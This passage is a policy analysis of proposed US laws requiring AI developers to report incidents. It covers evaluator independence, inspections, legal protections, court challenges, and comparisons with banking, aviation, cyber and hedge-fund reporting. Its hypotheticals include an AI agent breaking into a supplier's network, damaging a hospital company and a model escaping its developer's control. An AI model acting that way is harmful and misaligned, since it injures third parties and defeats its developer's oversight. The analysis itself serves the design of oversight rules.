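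Anthropic's draft bill contains a competing plan for outside checks, according to a Politico report of 16 October 2026 cited in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Only Commerce could then suspend the model, and it would need a court order.

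A warning could come much later depending on when those 72 hours start. Suppose an assessment runs from 1 March to 30 April, and on 10 March the evaluator concludes that the model can escape its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act would require a warning by 13 March, because its deadline runs from the evaluator's conclusion. Anthropic's bill, as Politico describes it, would allow the evaluator to wait until 3 May. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also said it went further than other leading developers had gone.

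Both plans let developers choose and pay the people who check them. An evaluator that earns most of its income from Larkmoor may hesitate to accuse it, even if the fee is fixed. The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard is that an assessor could lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be unsafe. But the Act would also protect even careless assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A stronger safeguard would be for Commerce to assign the assessors and pay them from a fee on developers. Companies would probably resist, since the industry has already objected to the June draft's audits and data-sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

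**Inspections.** Officials can find hidden incidents without reading every record. Suppose Larkmoor's security team recorded 200 alerts last year, including five incidents that it should have reported but didn't. An inspector who picks 20 alerts at random has about a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. Larkmoor had estimated a 25% chance of discovery, which was already enough to make reporting worthwhile under the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine. If that estimate covered only other sources of discovery and the two chances were independent, the inspection would raise the total chance to about 56%.

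The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security demand documents and testimony, but it mentions on-site inspection only to check whether a company has obeyed an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order an extra assessment of a very large developer, for example after an incident, but gives it no inspection power of its own. In September senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to CNA. If a company refused entry, inspectors might need a warrant, as workplace safety inspectors do under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), but they would not need evidence of a crime to get one.

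**Officials can check a company's reports against those of other companies.** An incident often leaves evidence with a victim, a cloud company or another developer. If the supplier reports a break-in from Larkmoor's internet addresses and Larkmoor reports nothing, officials know to contact Larkmoor. Warner's bill would help by giving all reports about the same incident a single reference number. Officials can compare exposure reports in the same way. If insurers report that Larkmoor has guaranteed $4 billion of their loans and Larkmoor reports $3 billion, at least one of the figures is wrong.

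### What protection should come with a report?

Protecting companies that report lowers the cost of reporting, so a smaller fine can be enough to make them report. If legal protection cut Larkmoor's cost from $40 million to $20 million, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine would outweigh that cost even at a 10% chance of discovery. But each protection makes it harder for victims or the public to hold someone responsible.

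**Lawsuits.** Suppose Larkmoor's agent causes $30 million of damage at a hospital company, and Larkmoor's report admits that staff ignored an alert. The hospital company's lawyers would want to use that report in court. Congress could bar courts from using the report as evidence but leave the original alert available to them, which is roughly the approach of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. The hospital company could still win, but it would have to find the alert without using the report. If the protection also covered the facts in the report, Larkmoor could keep damaging evidence out of court by reporting it.

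Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act limits the use of a developer's incident report in lawsuits. Under Warner's bill, a company that shared information about an incident would keep any legal privilege or trade-secret protection it already had. A separate part of the bill would protect companies from being sued for sharing information about foreign threats, but not for harm they had caused. Anthropic similarly argues in its June framework that following federal rules should not by itself give a company immunity under state law.

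**Time to correct a breach.** The Kill Switch Act would forgive minor or technical breaches that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery. This is sensible for a wrong date on a form, but the Act does not specify whose discovery counts. If the 30 days began only when Homeland Security noticed the breach, a company could ignore small duties until someone complained. A similar grace period for missing incident reports would remove the penalty, so companies would have no financial reason to report before an official caught them.

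Companies deserve more protection for honest mistakes in a hurried first report. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, and a company may fear that an early error will look like a lie. The FRONTIER Act excuses reasonable, good-faith statements in the reports that developers publish about new models, and Congress could extend this protection to incident reports.

**Freedom-of-information requests.** Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Kill Switch Act would exempt the non-public information that companies submit. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts only the licensed assessors' reports and related material, so incident reports would be protected only if an existing exemption applied, such as the one for confidential business information. That exemption might well apply, since the Supreme Court interpreted it broadly in *Food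 Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), but Larkmoor could not be certain when it filed.

Under a full exemption, journalists cannot check whether officials ignored a warning. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this by requiring an annual summary of incidents, without company names, for Congress and the president. The summary would be more useful if it also showed how many reports led to a warning and how long each warning took.

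**Classified material.** A report from Larkmoor might become classified once the NSA added what it knew about a foreign attacker. The payment company that needed to repair its software might then have nobody with permission to read the report. Warner's bill would require the NSA to write procedures for sharing intelligence with AI companies in less secret versions, such as summaries that leave out how the NSA learned something. Congress could apply the same approach to incident reports. Classification can also hide officials' mistakes, so the congressional intelligence committees would need access to the full reports.

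### Would the courts uphold the duty?

A confidential duty to report facts would probably survive a challenge, though recent cases make some kinds of report riskier than others.

**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. Courts have been more suspicious when a company has to express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies submit reports, which the state planned to publish, on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

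Reports that only the government reads are usually easier to defend, because the company does not have to deliver a message to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court rejected an investment firm's objection to telling regulators its holdings in confidence. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court that decided the X case also blocked a requirement for confidential assessments of how online services might expose children to harmful material, because companies had to give their views on what might harm children.

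An incident report is therefore easiest to defend in court when it contains facts, such as "our agent entered a supplier's network on 1 March". A summary of catastrophic risks is harder to defend because it requires a judgement, although a judgement about a company's own product is easier to defend than one about other people's speech. The FRONTIER Act's incident form also calls for an explanation of why an event counts as a critical safety incident. Commerce could reduce the legal risk by letting a developer report the facts without accepting that label. Duties to publish safety frameworks face a harder legal test because they force a company to speak to the public.

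**Self-incrimination.** The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves, but companies do not have this right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court required a man to hand over his company's records even though he was its only shareholder and the records might incriminate him. Larkmoor could not refuse to report on this ground. An engineer could still refuse to answer questions about their own possible crimes, unless the government promised not to use the answers against them.

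**Trade secrets.** The government can require a company to hand over trade secrets, but it may have to pay if it breaks a promise to protect them. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could amount to taking property if the law guaranteed secrecy when Monsanto submitted it, but not if the law openly allowed disclosure at that time. Congress should therefore specify from the start when an agency may share a report, so that the government doesn't risk having to pay compensation for, say, warning a bank about a flaw.

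**Agency authority.** A new law would avoid the dispute over whether the Defense Production Act authorized Biden's reporting order. The Supreme Court has long allowed agencies to demand reports from companies to check their compliance with the law, as in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). But unclear definitions have become riskier since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. If Congress leaves "loss of control" undefined, a judge could define the term more narrowly than Commerce had, and companies could delay reports while they disputed its meaning.

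The Kill Switch Act's fines could also be challenged in court because Homeland Security would impose them itself after a hearing, without a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil fines. The Court left room for agencies to punish breaches of some new duties created by Congress, and a duty to report AI incidents might qualify. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this risk by requiring the government to seek its fines in court. That would be slower, but the fines would be harder to overturn.

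## Has mandatory reporting worked in other industries?

Reporting systems in other industries have usually produced reports, but it is much harder to show that the reports prevented harm, partly because few agencies record what they did with them.

| System | Who reports what | Volume | Did officials use the reports? | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-activity reports | Banks and other financial firms report possible crimes | 4.8 million a year | Often, though most reports may never help a case | Unknown, apart from some recovered fraud losses |
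| Aviation | Operators must report accidents, and crews can report near misses | More than 1,000 accidents and about 100,000 other safety reports a year | Yes, but not always in time | Probably, though much else improved too |
| Cyber incidents | Banks and listed companies report serious attacks, and other critical infrastructure soon will | About 150 a year expected from banks | Little public evidence | Too early to tell |
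| Form PF | Hedge fund advisers report borrowing and investments | Quarterly from the largest advisers | Yes, but often after the event | No clear evidence |

### Banks and suspicious transactions

American banks have had to file suspicious-activity reports (SARs) since 1996. A bank generally files one when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, and it must not tell the customer. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that lets police and other agencies search them. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs that year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Firms also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which the law requires for cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they seem suspicious.

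Investigators do search this database. In fiscal 2025 the FBI could link SARs or cash reports to 39% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15% of those into international terrorism. At the IRS's criminal division, 11.7% of new investigations began with a report from the database, usually a SAR.

Those figures are shares of investigations, and FinCEN does not give the share of SARs that anyone used. Its FBI figures include about 20,000 SARs on people under investigation in five programmes. That equals 0.4% of the year's filings, but hundreds of other agencies also use the database. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, found that among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to follow-up inquiries in 2017. Banks would like to file fewer reports, and an investigator can read a SAR without contacting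 the bank, so actual use was probably higher.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that better figures don't exist because law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether a report was useful. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports helped. GAO also found that investigators using FinCEN's search portal had opened about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

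A suspicious activity report that nobody reads today may reveal a suspect's accounts in three years, so a low share of reports being used doesn't prove that the rest were useless. Doubling the dollar thresholds for filing would have cut the number of reports by 21% in 2018, but law enforcement agencies told the Government Accountability Office that losing those reports would harm their investigations.

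The clearest evidence of reduced harm comes from a much smaller FinCEN programme that traces stolen money sent abroad. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals, in which victims reported losing $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze half of that money and returned $95.5 million within the year. Each referral concerned a particular theft and went to people who could freeze the money.

### How high fines can hide the useful reports

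A company may hide an incident if the expected fine is too small. The economist Előd Takáts showed that a fine can also be too large. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled a bank and a government in four steps:

1. The bank pays to check a transaction and gets an imperfect sign of whether it is money laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to report it. A report can't convey exactly how suspicious the transaction looked.
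3. The government investigates, and tries harder if it has received a report.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine. A needless report costs the bank only the time it took to write.

The bank will therefore report even a transaction that looks innocent if:

**chance of laundering × chance the government finds it × fine > cost of reporting**

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 transactions are money laundering and the bank's checks are right 90% of the time. The checks flag 108 transactions, of which 9 are laundering. They clear the other 892, of which one is laundering. Each report costs $50, and the government has a 5% chance of discovering laundering that the bank did not report.

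With a fine of $500,000, failing to report an innocent-looking transaction has an expected cost of about $28, so the bank reports only the 108 transactions it has flagged. With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost rises to $56 and the bank reports all 1,000. The share of reports in which investigators find laundering then falls from one in 12 to one in 100, which is no better than picking transactions at random.

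A very small fine also fails, because if each check costs $5, the bank won't check anything unless the fine exceeds about $23,000. In the model, prosecutions therefore rise as fines increase from zero, then fall back to their starting level once fines are high enough that the bank reports everything.

Takáts also concluded that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Suppose the government responds to terrorism by investigating harder, which doubles its chance of discovering unreported laundering to 10%. The $500,000 fine that worked before now has an expected cost of $56 per innocent-looking transaction, so the bank starts reporting everything. Takáts suggested lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry, because they are meant to make banks think before filing.

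His evidence came from the United States, where FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

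This pattern fits the model but doesn't prove it. Investigators had new priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and prosecutors can charge a drug dealer with selling drugs instead of laundering the proceeds. Prosecutions also began to fall before FinCEN imposed any of these fines, although other penalties had been rising since 1996.

Takáts published the final version in 2011, and later research on Italy has had mixed results. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. It found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. However, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied the years after Italy told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk,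 and concluded that needless reports had probably increased. It also inferred from a model, without direct observation, that banks had missed less laundering.

Both findings could be right. An inspector can show a bank where its checks are weak, whereas a bank left to its own judgement has to guess what officials will later call suspicious. Neither study measured how much money criminals laundered.

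American officials now want to reduce the burden on banks. Orrick's *FinCEN and banking regulators propose overhaul of BSA/AML framework* (2026) describes an April proposal to judge banks more by whether their programmes work. The proposal accepts that banks cannot detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). That should weaken the incentive to report everything. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was also moving towards looser transaction reporting requirements, according to Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026). Looser requirements would mean fewer reports, but banks would still not learn which ones had helped.

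### Accidents and near misses in aviation

Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB investigates and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, decides whether to require them.

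A separate system for reporting near misses grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976.

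Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send NASA about 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes the names, adds many of the reports to a public database and alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if:

- the pilot broke the rule by accident
- the event involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification
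- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

A pilot who climbs 400 feet above the assigned altitude and doesn't report it may have their licence suspended if the FAA finds out from radar. Filing a report takes a few minutes and removes most of that risk. Conditions on this protection stop pilots from using it to escape punishment for deliberate violations or crashes.

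Mandatory notification suits accidents because wreckage is hard to hide, so an operator that doesn't report one will probably get caught. But a near miss may leave no evidence except the crew's memory. A threat of punishment would give the crew another reason to keep quiet, so the system rewards them for reporting.

Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s. Near-miss reports probably helped, but engines, training and cockpit warning systems also improved, and nobody can say how much of the decline came from the reports. Reporting is voluntary, so the database of reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

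A regulator can also overlook a danger in its own data. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA could have done the same analysis before the collision.

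### Three rules on cyberattacks

Since May 2022, banks have had to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has materially disrupted their operations or is reasonably likely to do so. A phone call or an email is enough. A bank's suppliers must also warn it as soon as possible about disruptions that last four hours or more. Regulators expected about 150 notices a year, few enough for someone to read each one carefully. The notices are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether regulators have used them to stop an attack from spreading.

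The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote its cyber incident rule for investors. A listed company must publicly disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision, but the attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. In 2024 some companies filed notices under this rule before they had decided whether an incident was material. An SEC official asked them to use a different part of the form for those notices, so that investors could recognise the material incidents. The SEC dealt with this small case of over-reporting by separating the two kinds of notice instead of lowering fines.

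The broadest rule, required by the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), isn't yet in force. Congress passed the act in March 2022 and told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the details. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). They would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA could subpoena companies for information (Poireault, *US*, 2026).

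CISA missed deadlines for the final rule in October 2025 and May 2026, then missed a September target. On 1 October it sent the rule to the White House budget office for review, the last major step before publication. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the law passed.

Much of the dispute is about how many companies the proposal would cover. It relied on sector descriptions that officials had written for planning, many of them in 2015, and both industry and members of Congress objected that it was too broad, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The definition of a reportable incident is also open to argument, because it includes a "substantial" loss of confidentiality and a "serious" impact on safety, and a company would have to judge both within three days.

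Companies also complain about having to report the same attack several times. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposed rule would exempt companies that report to another federal agency if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

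Although Congress did not write CIRCIA for AI, the law could also cover some AI developers, because information technology is one of the 16 sectors. If a spy copied a developer's model weights, the developer might have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality. A model's escape from its developer's control would fit the law's reporting criteria less easily, unless the model also broke into a covered company's systems.

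### What Form PF shows about hedge funds

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered regulators to collect data on private funds. Investment advisers that manage at least $150 million in private funds must now file Form PF with the SEC. The largest hedge fund advisers file within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The form shows how much a fund has borrowed, who its main lenders are, how quickly its investors can withdraw and what broad types of asset it holds. It generally doesn't name each bond, so a regulator could see that a fund had invested heavily in corporate debt without knowing that the debt came from data centres.

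FSOC and other regulators can see Form PF data. The Federal Reserve uses it to measure hedge funds' leverage, which it reported this year was at its highest since 2013. Form PF has therefore helped officials notice a growing weakness, but it has been much less useful in a crisis.

In March 2020, as the pandemic began, hedge funds sold large amounts of US government bonds, and the Federal Reserve had to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds to steady the market. At the time, the funds' latest quarterly filings on Form PF covered their positions only up to the end of December, and filings covering March were not due until the end of May. Economists Kruttli, Monin and colleagues later used Form PF data to show that hedge funds' exposure to these bonds had doubled between 2018 and February 2020, to $2.4 trillion, and that the average fund trading the bonds cut its exposure by almost 20%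 in March. Regulators had received much of the data on the build-up before the crisis, but they received details of the selling too late to help.

The SEC has since added a faster report for emergencies. Since December 2023, large hedge fund advisers have had 72 hours to report certain events, such as a fund losing about 20% of its value within ten business days. That is quick enough to help officials contain a crisis, but a fund that has lost that much may already be selling assets. By September 2025, the SEC had three times postponed separate improvements to the reporting form.

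Firms that manage only a family's money don't have to file Form PF. One of them, Archegos, which managed one man's fortune, collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. It had borrowed from several banks, and none of them knew the full size of its bets.

### Do these lessons apply to AI?

Over-reporting should be easier to manage in AI because there are so few companies. Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. Officials could phone each developer to ask how serious an event was, whereas Takáts assumed that a bank could not convey this. They could also tell each developer which of its reports had helped, which would be much harder for FinCEN to do for its 335,000 filers.

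Five companies could still flood an agency with reports of trivial incidents, because the AI bills would penalise companies for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly. Takáts's result comes from the same imbalance. Clearer definitions would be a better remedy than smaller fines, since the fines also have to deter very rich companies from hiding serious incidents.

NASA's system is harder to copy for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Removing a name can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but people in the industry would have recognized OpenAI in an account of the Hugging Face breach even without its name. Protecting a developer would require limits on who could read its report and how the government could use it. Immunity may also matter less to a developer than to a pilot, because it can't stop customers from leaving for a rival. Congress could still copy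 the separation between NASA and the FAA, for example by letting CAISI receive reports of near misses while another office pursued fines.

AI changes so quickly that a delay like CIRCIA's would be a serious problem for an AI reporting law. Congress passed CIRCIA before ChatGPT existed, and the law's main reporting duties are still not in force. An AI law that passed in 2027 and took as long to implement would start in about 2032. Congress could avoid much of this delay by writing the main triggers and deadlines into the law, then letting an agency revise them. Quarterly reports would also go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, a report as old as the Form PF data was in March 2020 would describe models that could manage tasks only about two-thirds as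 long as those current models could manage.

It will also be difficult to show that an AI reporting duty has worked. Aviation officials can compare accident rates over decades, but there has been no AI catastrophe to compare with. If a duty began in 2028 and no catastrophe had occurred by 2033, the duty might not be the reason. Officials could instead measure what happened after each report, such as how quickly they warned someone and how many software flaws suppliers repaired. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable, since they may be the only evidence available before the first disaster.

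The lack of an agreed measure of danger is a harder problem. A bank can count $10,000 in cash, and the FAA counts a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided. Khan points out that no one has an accepted way to measure loss of control or a model's ability to speed up AI research. Incident reports should therefore depend on events that officials can verify, such as a break-in. For dangers that appear only in tests, developers could send the test and its results so officials don't have to rely on the company's own rating.

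Debt is easier to measure than a model's abilities, so the lessons of Form PF apply more directly to exposure reports. Quarterly reports could show which funds had borrowed to invest in data centres, if the form asked for that detail. Regulators would also need quick notice of problems between reports, for example within 72 hours of a major tenant failing to pay rent. The lender should have to send this notice as well as the data centre's owner, because the owner, like Archegos, might not have to file anything.
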